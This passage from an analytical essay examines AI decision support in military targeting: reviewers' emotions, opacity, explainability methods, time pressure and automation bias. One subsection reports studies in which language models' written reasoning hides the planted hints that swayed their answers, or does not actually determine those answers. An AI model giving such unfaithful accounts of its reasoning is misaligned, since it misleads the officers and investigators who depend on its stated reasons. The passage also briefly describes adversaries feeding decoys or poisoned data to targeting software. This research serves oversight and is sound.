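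The dispute continued in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, where *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) criticised Heller's faith in technology. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller accused his critics of idealising people.

### What a screen and a ranked list remove

Psychologists call an emotion *integral* when it arises from the decision at hand and *incidental* when it carries over from something else. A reviewer's distress at seeing a child on the warehouse roof is integral. If she is angry because a rocket killed her friend yesterday, and this warehouse had nothing to do with it, her anger is incidental. Revenge can be harder to classify because the target may be the man who fired the rocket, but even then her anger is no evidence about who else is in the building.

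Regan and Mullaney, Wilson, and Greipl mainly defend integral emotions. The anger in the balloon experiments was entirely incidental, and some of the anger in the Army surveys probably was too. Emotion about the people in front of a soldier may therefore tend to restrain violence, while leftover anger tends to increase it.

A ranked list of targets probably removes more distress about victims than anger at the enemy. A summary with a stated function, a score and a damage estimate may not show a child who would be harmed, while anger about yesterday's attack doesn't depend on what the summary shows. In *Black Box Warfare*, vengeful participants approved more strikes.

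An Israeli officer's comments on Lavender in the Guardian's 2024 report fit both sides of the argument. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier, which is close to Arkin's view. He also said that everyone there had lost people on October 7, that the machine "did it coldly", and that this made it easier. They were still grieving, and the software seems to have made it easier to act on that grief.

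Software can reduce the effect of leftover anger because, if nobody changes the settings, it ranks a building the same way the day after an attack as the day before. An angry analyst working by hand might not. But angry commanders can still change the settings or the rules. The Israeli military's reported limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior operative dates from the first weeks after the October 7 attack. Outsiders cannot tell whether anger influenced that limit. If it did, officers applied a rule shaped by anger to many targets.

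Distance removes fear for one's own life, an integral emotion that few people would miss. An air-defence crew keeps that fear because the missile on its screen may be coming towards it. But distance does not always remove pity. Renic and Schwarz mention numerous accounts of intimacy and strain among drone crews, and think that dehumanisation in the drone programme happened mainly at the level of policy. A crew may watch a man play with his children for days before a strike, while an officer in the same building reads only the man's identification number. How much a person sees of the target's life probably affects her feelings more than her distance from the target does.

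### The burden of killing

*Moral injury* is lasting guilt, shame or loss of trust in people who have done, or failed to prevent, something that violates their moral beliefs. Renic and Schwarz quote an argument by Cappuccio and colleagues that autonomous weapons could spare soldiers this injury by relieving them of the burden of killing. *The impact of reported direct and indirect killing on mental health symptoms* (2010) found evidence of this burden among 2,797 American soldiers who had returned from Iraq, 40 per cent of whom said they had killed or been responsible for killing. Killing predicted symptoms of PTSD, alcohol abuse, anger and relationship problems, even after the researchers controlled for combat exposure. These problems often accompany moral injury but are distinct from it.

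Decision support offers less relief because a person still approves the strike. She may feel little at the time, then learn from the news weeks later that a family was in the house. The article in Ethik und Militär argues that soldiers who judge success only by results are more vulnerable to moral injury, particularly when the results depend on things they cannot control. Reviewers who rely on software they cannot inspect face this lack of control every day.

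Her interests also conflict with those of the people she may kill. The reluctance that makes killing painful may also make her look at the folder again. If a summary spares her that reluctance and she approves more doubtful strikes as a result, she suffers less but civilians are harmed. But protecting soldiers from the strain of killing could conceivably protect civilians later, because killing predicted anger, and angry soldiers were more likely to mistreat civilians. Both links are only correlations, and the second concerns soldiers who met civilians face to face.

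### Feelings at the moment of decision

Little of this research measures what people feel while they use an AI decision aid. The anger experiments did not involve AI, and the cadet studies at West Point and in Australia tested whether people followed advice. *Black Box Warfare* comes closest with its result on vengefulness. But vengefulness is an attitude people may hold for years, and the result does not show how participants reacted to a particular target, or whether they would have reacted differently to a video of the people there.

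An experiment could test whether ranked summaries remove integral emotion but leave incidental anger unchanged. Some reviewers would see ranked summaries, and others would see full video of the same targets. The researchers would make half of each group angry beforehand and, after each decision, ask all reviewers what they felt. Both the video and the files linked to the summaries would include reasons to hold fire, such as a child on a roof. If the hypothesis is correct, reviewers with summaries should report less distress and miss more of the children than those with video, and angry reviewers should approve more strikes in both groups.

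## What can transparency mean when the system is opaque?

An officer who feels uneasy about the warehouse may be unable to say why. The software that labels it "rocket depot, 85%" can usually display a reason, but that reason may have little to do with how the software produced the label.

### Opacity in practice and in principle

Wood and Rebera distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque *in practice* if someone could explain how it works but its user lacks the skill or time to find out. Engineers can face this problem too, because a large model has more internal connections than anyone could trace, and a team that retrains it every few weeks may replace it before a reviewer has finished. A system is opaque *in principle* if nobody, including its developers, can fully explain it. For example, a neural network that recognises depots learns its own patterns from examples, and the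 patterns in its inner layers may not match any idea that people have a word for.

Training, better screens and more time reduce opacity in practice. They can't supply a full explanation where none exists, so any explanation of a system that is opaque in principle has to be partial or simplified. Wood and Rebera think nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. An officer often can't tell which kind of opacity she is facing, because she sees the same unexplained number whether the reasons behind it are too technical for her or unknown to everyone.

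### One recommendation, explained six ways

Developers have several ways of showing users something about a recommendation. The table applies them to an invented recommendation to strike the warehouse.

| Method | What the officer might see |
|---|---|
| Source data and its age | Drone video, 2 days old; two intercepted calls, 9 days old; satellite picture, 5 months old |
| Confidence figure | Rocket depot, 85% |
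| Feature highlighting | A coloured patch over the trucks and crates in the picture |
| Counterfactual | Without the two calls, this site would rank 212th instead of 14th |
| Readable model | Trucks at night, 3 points; calls to a rocket unit, 4 points; total 7, where 6 is enough to list a site |
| Written reasons | "Trucks unload long crates at night, and a telephone at the site has contacted a rocket unit." |

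The source data give the officer the most to check. She can see that the satellite picture is five months old and ask whether anyone has moved in since. But the data don't show how much weight the program gave each item, or what information it never received.

The usefulness of a confidence figure depends heavily on its wording. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, compare two ways of presenting a forecast. A screen could show a 90 per cent chance of an uprising, or it could show that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same warning signs. For the warehouse, the second version might read: "Of 200 sites with similar trucks and calls that analysts later checked, 170 held rockets." The officer can then ask where those sites were and how the analysts checked them. The answers matter because a model can fail in unfamiliar surroundings.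 In Probasco and colleagues' example, a program that learns to spot flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may do badly in Germany.

Feature highlighting marks the parts of an image that most affected the result. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) repeats a cautionary example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She showed two highlighted versions of the same photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they looked almost the same. A highlighted patch over the trucks therefore shows the officer where the program found its evidence but not how it interpreted the trucks, and the patch might look the same if the label were "furniture store".

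A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In the example, it shows that the ranking depends on two telephone calls, so the officer knows to ask who made them. However, many changes might lower the warehouse's rank, and a designer has to choose which to display. A counterfactual also describes how the program behaves rather than what the building contains, so deleting the calls would lower the warehouse's rank even if it were full of rockets.

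If a model is simple enough to read, the officer can redo the sum and object that four points is too many for two calls. But the inputs may still come from opaque software, such as the image model that detected the trucks. Developers sometimes build a readable *surrogate*, a second model that imitates the outputs of an opaque one. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, points out that a surrogate is only an approximation, and cites critics who call the result "ersatz understanding". If a surrogate matches the original on 95 per cent of sites, for one site in 20 it explains a result that the original did not give. Even where the two agree, they may have reached the same result in different ways.

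### Do a language model's written reasons match its answer?

Written reasons are the easiest to read and probably the most persuasive, because they resemble a colleague's explanation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for trusting them as an account of how a model reached its answer. The reasons must be enough to determine the answer, they must include everything in the request that influenced the answer, and changing them must change the answer. Suppose an officer types, "The general thinks this is a depot. Do you agree?" If the general's opinion swayed the model, reasons that mention only trucks and calls fail the second condition.

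Researchers test that condition by planting hints in questions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 openly available models that write out a long working text before their final answer. Young added misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer. When a hint changed the answer, the working text acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Young also cites a 2025 study by Anthropic, which found rates of 25 per cent for its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

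An officer may see only the final answer, which can reveal even less than the model's working text. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. In 55.4 per cent of them, words related to the hint appeared in the working text but not in the final answer. In another 11.8 per cent, they appeared in neither.

These percentages are rough. Young searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for reasons unrelated to the hint, especially in a long working text. Some models might also have chosen the wrong answer without the hint. But the gap was very large for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, where 93 per cent of the working texts contained a hint word and none of the 819 final answers did.

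Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether changing a model's written reasoning changes its answer. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its reasoning and made it continue from there. With Google's small Gemma-2-9B model, the altered step led to a wrong answer only 3.9 per cent of the time on school mathematics, but 40.9 per cent of the time on a set of hard reasoning problems. On the easy problems, the model nearly always reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so the written steps can't have determined it. The steps mattered more on hard problems, which makes them more informative to read but also means that one false statement in an intelligence summary could lead to a wrong conclusion.

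The wording of a step is also a poor guide to its importance. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, reran small models 50 times from each point in their reasoning to see which steps changed the likely answer. In one geometry problem, two steps looked like the same kind of self-check, but the first made no difference and the second raised the chance that the model would reach its eventual answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. When the researchers asked other language models to identify the important steps, the more capable ones did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score.

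All these experiments used exam questions, mathematics or puzzles, and many of the models were small. None of the 2026 studies tested the leading closed models. Young tested a small model from Nvidia's Nemotron family, which Palantir says the Pentagon uses. In 32.2 per cent of that model's cases, hint words appeared in the working text but not in the final answer. The newest models may do better or worse than those tested.

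Written reasons can still help an officer if she treats them as claims about the warehouse. She can check the video to see whether trucks really unload crates at night, and if they do, that is evidence whether or not the model relied on it. But she can't safely assume that the reasons on the screen are the only ones behind the recommendation, or that the recommendation would change if one of them turned out to be false.

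### A strike can be logged but unexplained

Explanations serve the approver, records serve investigators and disclosure serves the public, and a military can provide one of these without the others.

Suppose the headquarters keeps a complete log of the warehouse decision. An investigator can find the video, the software version, the 85 per cent score and the name of the officer, who approved the strike after 20 seconds. The investigator may still be unable to tell why the score was 85 rather than 40, which the officer didn't know either. A good explanation can also go unrecorded, if an analyst explains the evidence carefully over the telephone and nobody writes it down. If the log contains the language model's written reasons, the investigator will know what the officer read, but those reasons may be misleading and don't establish what produced the recommendation.

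Marijan quotes an Israeli colonel who said he was sometimes "satisfied with traceability, not explainability". The colonel wanted to understand and monitor the critical parts of the process without knowing what every "neuron" was doing. That may be enough to run an operation, but Marijan argues that some explanation is necessary after a possible war crime, to establish whether the system malfunctioned or a person made the wrong decision. Investigators may want to rerun the same inputs through the same model, so an armed force that replaces its language models within months, as the Pentagon has, would need to archive each version or keep access to it.

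Marijan calls openness towards a military's own personnel "internal transparency" and openness towards outsiders "external transparency". Governments find internal transparency much easier to promise. For example, the political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 calls for methods and documentation that a country's own defence personnel can audit.

Secrecy can keep both the explanation and the log from the public, so outsiders can't tell a strike that officers understood and recorded well from one that nobody understood. Secrecy is also an issue in the inquiry into the Minab school strike. Militaries have reason to be cautious, since details of a system could help an enemy feed it false data. But they can disclose some facts without disclosing everything. Marijan notes that some states have given approximate numbers of their nuclear warheads, which doesn't require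 publishing the designs. A military could similarly publish how often its identifications proved wrong, though figures detailed enough to show that the system fails in fog could help an enemy.

### Must a commander understand the system?

Arthur Holland Michel argued in a 2020 United Nations report that armed forces can use military AI responsibly only if it is highly understandable and predictable. He prefers "understandable" to "explainable", Marijan explains, because the word takes account of what the user can grasp, and an explanation that only an engineer can follow doesn't help an officer. On this view, a commander who doesn't understand a system can't foresee when it will fail, and so shouldn't rely on it when lives are at stake. The ICRC and the US Department of Defense also consider explainability relevant to responsible use.

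Wood replies that commanders mainly need to predict what a system will do, and that they can learn to do this without knowing why the system does it. He thinks explanations are most valuable to the people who design and repair systems. Giving explanations to users carries a risk, because a military may treat them as a formality and conclude that anyone can operate any system that provides them.

Wood argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) that people should see themselves as handlers of opaque systems, much as soldiers handle combat dogs. His main example, from the 2024 article, is his dog, Buddy. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing. One means that Buddy knows there is food nearby and is trying to get to it before Wood can stop him, so Wood needs to leash him at once. Wood could describe this sniffing to a stranger as "faster and more frantic", but the stranger would need to know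 how Buddy normally sniffs to recognise it. An expert in animal psychology might understand dogs far better than Wood but still be worse at predicting Buddy's behaviour.

Wood therefore wants handlers of AI to get to know a system as it develops, by taking part in its training, seeing its early mistakes, trying to trick it and helping to repair it after it fails in the field. He also divides trust into parts. Testing can show that an opaque system is capable and reliable, and even that it holds back when a target is unclear, but it is doubtful whether a machine could ever be sincere.

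Some military experience supports him. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and they didn't need to understand its inner workings to notice. But they could see for themselves when it was wrong. That is easy if the "tank" in a video is plainly a tractor, but hard if software has linked a man to an armed group through his telephone records. So familiarity can replace an explanation for a tank detector, but hardly for software that scores people by their telephone records.

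### Updates, deception and the limits of the dog comparison

Software can change overnight in a way a dog's brain can't, which limits how far an operator can rely on her experience with it. If a system has made no mistakes in *n* checked cases, its true error rate could still be as high as roughly 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Suppose an operator learns the truth about ten recommendations a week, which is probably optimistic, and all of them are correct. After 13 weeks she has 130 cases, and the error rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent, which would mean 23 mistakes a day at 1,000 targets a day. If developers then install a new version, as they did every 90 days during Scarlet Dragon, she can't be sure how much of her experience still applies.

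Marijan wants militaries to re-evaluate a system after every update, and raises the idea of recertifying it before using it in a new environment. Engineers can rerun thousands of old cases in an afternoon, so they can quickly rebuild the test record after an update. The handler takes longer to regain her feel for the system because she has to build it up case by case.

Test records are also limited because they describe performance under conditions the testers chose, and in war the enemy can change those conditions. An enemy who learns that the software looks for trucks at night can move the rockets in bread vans by day and send empty trucks to a school after dark. Wood acknowledges that AI can fail because of poisoned data or electronic warfare, whereas an animal is more likely to fail out of fear or frenzy. Marijan cites the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who argues that adversaries have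 reason to steer a conflict toward situations an AI system wasn't trained for.

People can deceive dogs too, but a confused dog may hesitate, circle or look back at its handler. A ranking program may show the same "85%" for the decoy as for a real depot. An explanation can help an officer investigate a possible trick in a way that familiarity with the program can't. If the screen shows that the program flagged the school only because trucks arrived there after dark, an officer who suspects deception knows to check the trucks.

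Wood also accepts that networked software can spread one mistake across many platforms at once. Every headquarters using the same model may make the same error, whereas a dog that misreads a smell endangers only one patrol. He concludes that such systems need much closer human supervision than animals do, which is hard to reconcile with using Maven to reduce staffing.

### Should people and machines meet the same standard?

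Another of Wood's arguments against demanding transparency is that people trust each other all the time without being able to see into each other's minds. Klein's fire officer ordered his crew out of a burning house without knowing what was wrong, and they obeyed him. If a colonel may act on a feeling she can't explain, it seems unfair to reject a machine because it can't explain its output.

People's stated reasons can be as unreliable as a language model's. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position could have affected their choice. The experiment closely resembles Young's tests with planted hints.

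It makes sense to hold officers and software to the same standard of accuracy. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, a regular environment and good feedback, also apply to software, and neither an officer nor a program deserves trust merely for sounding certain. But there are good reasons to demand more evidence that software meets the standard. Its mistakes can repeat across a whole army. They are also harder to anticipate, since a tired officer may confuse a warehouse with a depot, but software can confuse objects that look nothing alike to a person. The evidence is also easier to get, because engineers can run a program on thousands of past cases and change one input at a time. An officer given the same test would get tired and remember the earlier cases.

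The officer has an advantage of her own, because her superior can question her. She may not know why the warehouse feels wrong, but she can probably name something that is missing, such as guards or a fence. Her answer may not describe the cause of her feeling, just as a model's written reasons may not describe the cause of its output. But it still gives the superior something to check, and he can then ask how often the software has been right about buildings like this one.

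### Strategies too novel to understand

A plan for a whole campaign is much harder to check in advance than a claim that a building holds rockets. In *Alien Oracles*, Andrew Hill, who also co-wrote *Meat Versus Machines*, and the Army officer Dustin Blair (2025) expect advanced AI to propose strategies that are brilliant but incomprehensible. They argue that the more creative a machine's strategy is, the harder it will be for people to understand. Their best example is a move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake but which turned out to be pivotal. They compare any reassuring explanation an AI might offer for such a strategy to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents. Commanders would have to follow advice they don't understand or risk losing to an enemy who follows such advice.

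The comparison with Go has limits because AlphaGo could play enormous numbers of games under fixed rules, each with a clear winner, while a wartime strategy gets one trial against an enemy whose rules nobody knows. The historical example, General Grant's march on Vicksburg in 1863, doesn't really illustrate opacity, because General Sherman understood the plan well enough to say exactly what worried him. He thought it reckless for Grant to cut loose from his own supply lines.

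Hill and Blair propose cross-checks between independently developed AI systems instead of explanations. They borrow the idea from artillery, where crews fire only if separate calculations agree. If the systems agree, the recommendation goes to the commander, and if they disagree, people investigate.

Comparing the outputs of two systems could catch many ordinary errors, provided that the systems are independent. Suppose each system mislabels one building in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will mislabel the same building only one time in 100. But if both rely on the same five-month-old satellite picture, they could both be wrong almost one time in ten, and their agreement would make the commander more confident in the wrong label.

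Cross-checks are less suited to the problem that Hill and Blair started with. If only one system finds the brilliant strategy, the others will recommend something else, and the decision will go to people who by assumption can't understand that strategy. If several systems propose the same strange plan, the commander learns that it isn't one program's quirk, but not whether it will work against a real enemy, because the systems may all have been trained on similar simulations.

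## Do explanations help a person who has little time?

An explanation gives an officer something to check, but she needs time to read it and usually more to check it. If a headquarters adds explanations to its target list and still allows three minutes per target, she may decide better, or she may spend that time reading instead of looking at the pictures. Psychologists have tested how people decide when they get more explanation and less time. Most of their participants were students or paid volunteers, though a few recent experiments used soldiers and aircrew.

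### What a time limit does by itself

People in a hurry use less of the information in front of them. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier research in which time pressure narrowed people's attention and reduced their working memory. Time pressure also strengthens anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion one sees, because moving away from it takes effort and hurried people stop sooner. A reviewer whose screen opens with "rocket depot, 85%" starts from that label.

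Time limits seem to increase misses more than false alarms. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021), people searching X-ray images of bags were right 90.4 per cent of the time under a loose limit and 83.7 per cent under a tight one. Misses rose by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4. Accuracy was two points lower with an automated aid than without it, so the aid did not make up for the loss. A hurried reviewer could likewise overlook the market stalls inside the warehouse.

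Good advice can make up for a lack of time, as Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) found in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They asked 129 American volunteers whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system, and could then change their own. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

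With two seconds to look, participants were right about 63 per cent of the time on their own and 77.6 per cent with advice. With ten seconds, the figures were about 68 and 79.8 per cent. The advice therefore reduced the gap between the two time limits from about five points to about two. But people with advice still did much worse than the software alone, because they sometimes overruled it when it was right and followed it when it was wrong. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that when the system contradicted them, they switched to its answer about half the time if it was right and about 40 per cent of the time if it was wrong.

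The equivalent estimates for the West Point cadets were half and one in ten. The cadets had learned which wing and tail shapes to look for, whereas the volunteers were comparing strangers' faces that had already disappeared from the screen. The volunteers had little to check the advice against except their own confidence. In trials with wrong advice, people who were guessing switched 33 per cent of the time, and people who felt certain switched 6.7 per cent.

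Hua and colleagues expected people to accept more of the system's errors under the tightest time limit, but found no significant increase. However, the system made only two errors at each limit. Accuracy on those trials fell after the advice by 44 per cent with a two-second limit and by 31 per cent with a ten-second limit, so a larger experiment might well find a difference.

Time pressure can also make people use advice less. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and others in which people answered, saw the AI's advice and answered again. People usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider, presumably because changing one's mind takes time. Shortening the time before the first answer did not consistently make them rely on it more. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), however, people examining tissue samples moved slightly closer to the AI's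 estimate under time pressure, from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Their confidence hardly changed. A shorter deadline may therefore not always produce automation bias.

### The *Vincennes* and the airliner that was climbing

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards it. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* (1988) that the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter. The missiles hit it nine miles from the ship, a distance it would have covered in about a minute and a half at 360 knots.

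The ship's screens showed the correct figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* reported that at least one other American ship nearby had the same data and read them correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. The newspaper's *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the Pentagon faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he passed to the captain.

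The captain acted on what his crew told him the system showed, so he probably believed he was following the data. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, but the investigation's findings suggest a different mistake. A warning against distrusting computers would not have helped the captain.

Stress may not be the whole explanation either. According to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, the captain asked about the aircraft by its tracking number, 4474, but the computer had given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. The answer he received, "descending, speed 450 knots", described the American jet. A local airport's website carries less weight than the investigation, but if its account is right, the system's design contributed to the error.

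The *Vincennes* crew had access to accurate source data, which is what many advocates of transparency ask for. Somebody still had to read the right number for the right aircraft during a gunfight, and then notice that it contradicted what everyone expected. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reports that the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, later complained that operational tests of the ship's Aegis combat system had left out that kind of stress. The laboratory experiments that followed have the same weakness, because a countdown on a screen is much less frightening than an aircraft that may be about to attack.

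### Clearer displays, shorter limits

Much of the later research uses the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes its three levels. At Level 1, the system shows its goals and proposed action. Level 2 adds its reasoning, and Level 3 adds the likely outcome if the user agrees, and how uncertain that outcome is. In the warehouse example, Level 1 might show "strike with artillery", Level 2 might add the trucks and the telephone calls as reasons, and Level 3 might add the expected damage to the houses next door.

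Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have tested such displays in a simulated control room for uncrewed vehicles. A map shows an area to search and several vehicles that could go there. Software recommends one, and the participant accepts or rejects it. In one study, *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 73 undergraduates worked through 150 missions. The task is a reasonable stand-in for matching aircraft or weapons to targets.

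Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds per mission and either a more or a less transparent display. People judged the advice less accurately with 12 seconds and reported a higher workload. The more transparent display made people more accurate overall, but it did not protect them from the effects of the shorter limit. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, add that people with less time caught fewer of the software's errors. A headquarters that introduces better explanations but halves the review time could therefore end up no better off, or worse.

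Extra information did not slow people down in this kind of task. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people with more transparent displays made better decisions, reached correct ones faster and found the work less demanding. The 2022 systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes several other experiments in which transparency improved accuracy or response times. A well-designed display can do some of the work that users would otherwise do in their heads.

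Faster decisions can also be a sign that people are checking advice less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) found that people with more transparent advice checked it less and decided sooner, but were no more accurate. *Transparent Automated Advice* also mentions research in which transparency made people worse at judging advice because they became more inclined to agree with it. If an officer approves targets faster after an upgrade, her speed alone doesn't show whether she understands the recommendations better or finds them more convincing and has stopped checking them.

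Confidence figures helped less than reasons. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also covers a test in which the software labelled its confidence "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the label showed lower confidence, people took longer and rejected more of the advice, including more of the good advice, but they didn't get better at telling good advice from bad. If reviewers respond to percentages in the same way, lowering "85%" to "60%" would reduce strikes on real depots as well as on wrongly labelled buildings.

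Designers could also withhold the recommendation and show only the information behind it, so that users have to think for themselves. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* and found that people decided faster and more accurately with a recommendation. Those without one seemed to study the extra information more closely, but that information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites an experiment on nutrition in which people who saw explanations without recommendations learned more. The two results are compatible because practice that builds skill may produce worse decisions in the meantime, which is easier to accept in a training school than in a headquarters at war.

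Explanations may also fail when the task fills the user's memory. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), participants had to identify which of several ships was hostile by making moves and watching how the ships reacted. The time they took showed that they were reading the aid's reasoning, but reading it did not make them more accurate. Keeping track of earlier moves may have left them too little capacity to use the reasoning. Or they may not have needed it, since participants who picked the right ship also recognised what it was doing 93 per cent of the time.

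These experiments probably apply better to some stages of targeting than to others. In the uncrewed-vehicle task, the screen shows everything needed to find the right answer. The same may be true when staff compare the range and fuel of two aircraft, but it is not true when an officer is trying to establish what a building is used for.

### Written reasons and a running clock

The explanations in the vehicle task were compact displays that people used repeatedly, whereas a paragraph of text has to be read afresh each time. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how long people spent reconsidering a decision after seeing an AI's suggestion. Compared with giving no explanation, highlighting the important features nearly doubled the time, a bar chart multiplied it by 3.2 and a written explanation multiplied it by 4. At that rate, an officer who would otherwise spend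 15 seconds on a recommendation would spend a minute on one with a written explanation, which would add 12.5 hours over 1,000 targets.

People also spent only about half as long on their second decision when the AI's answer matched their first. This saves time when both are right, but if an officer and the software have both mistaken a school for a barracks, the officer will probably skim the explanation that might have revealed the mistake.

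In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) combined written reasons with a time limit. They asked 302 online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task in which people do little better than chance. Each worker judged 24 reviews, answering once before and once after seeing an AI's advice, which was wrong half the time. One group saw only the advice, another also saw highlighted words, and a third saw reasons written by ChatGPT. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to justify the advice even when it was wrong. For a third of the reviews, workers earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

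People with written reasons were better both at accepting right advice and at rejecting wrong advice when there was no timer, but they became significantly worse at both with one. Highlighting also worked less well under the timer. One participant admitted to just going along with the AI in the timed cases. Written reasons still gave the highest accuracy overall, so the result doesn't justify removing them, but a test without a deadline can overstate how well written reasons protect against errors.

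The countdown made workers rush even though they had enough time. They took about 30 seconds per review without the timer but only 20 with it, leaving a third of the allowed time unused. A headquarters screen that shows how many targets are waiting could also rush reviewers whose formal time limit looks adequate.

Haduong and Smith's task involved fake hotel reviews rather than air strikes, and they expect experts to behave differently from online workers. But the task resembles some targeting work in one respect, because participants could not easily tell whether the advice was right. Explanations reduced aversion in *Black Box Warfare*, but that result does not show whether they would help tired officers with a long queue reject bad recommendations.

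### Answering before seeing the advice

Some researchers have tried changing when the user sees the AI's suggestion instead of how it is explained. A user who has to give her own answer first can't anchor on the machine's. Swaroop and colleagues tested this with logic puzzles in which people used a list of symptoms and rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Each recommendation came with a short explanation.

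In the main experiment, 316 online participants worked for 20 minutes, without a timer or with one that suggested 60 seconds per puzzle. The accuracy score gives half credit for a second-best medicine. The last column shows how often participants gave the AI's answer when it was second-best or wrong.

| | Accuracy score | Seconds per puzzle | Followed poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timer | 66% | 86 | n/a |
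| No AI, timer | 51% | 44 | n/a |
| Advice shown at once, no timer | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Advice shown at once, timer | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first, no timer | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first, timer | 76% | 55 | 44% |

The AI was most useful to people under time pressure, raising their score from 51 to 74 per cent. But people who saw its advice immediately followed far more of its poor advice with a timer than without one, even though every recommendation came with an explanation. Answering before seeing the advice prevented most of that increase and took 14 seconds longer per puzzle.

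The two groups' overall scores were nearly the same, despite a 15-point difference in how often they followed poor advice. The AI gave poor advice on 40 per cent of puzzles, so the difference affected about six puzzles in 100, and some of those answers still earned half credit. A similar average can therefore hide errors that would be serious in targeting, where those six cases might be buildings that should never have been on the target list.

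On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy from 55 to 70 per cent among people who tended to over-rely on the AI. The others were about as accurate either way, but took longer when they answered first. People's tendency to over-rely was fairly stable during the session, but personality questionnaires did not reliably predict it.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Once they had worked against the timer, they kept answering quickly after it was gone. This is a concern for armed forces that train for speed, because an officer who has spent a week approving targets that could drive away within minutes may decide just as quickly about a building that will not move.

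People who answer before seeing the AI's advice can still judge badly. Hua and colleagues' volunteers answered first on every trial, as the West Point cadets did under their limits of 7 or 10 seconds, but the volunteers still abandoned many correct answers. Swaroop and colleagues also cite a concern that experts who have worked out their own answer pay less attention to advice afterwards, even when it is good.

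The method is also harder to use in targeting than in a puzzle. Under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues' participants took about a third longer when they answered first. If the same ratio held in a headquarters, work now done by ten reviewers would need 13 or 14 to keep the same pace. An officer also has to see the evidence itself to form her own view, because a summary written by a language model may already contain the conclusion. Even if the screen hides the label and the score, she knows she is being shown the warehouse because a person or a system had flagged it as a target.

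### Soldiers and aircrew with seconds to decide

Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Participants played drone operators and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, sometimes with a recommendation from an AI. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. The rest were dilemmas, in which an attack would kill enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the clearly justified cases, 2 per cent of the clearly wrong ones and 60 per cent of the dilemmas. The researchers did not find that the AI or the shorter time limit changed how often people attacked.

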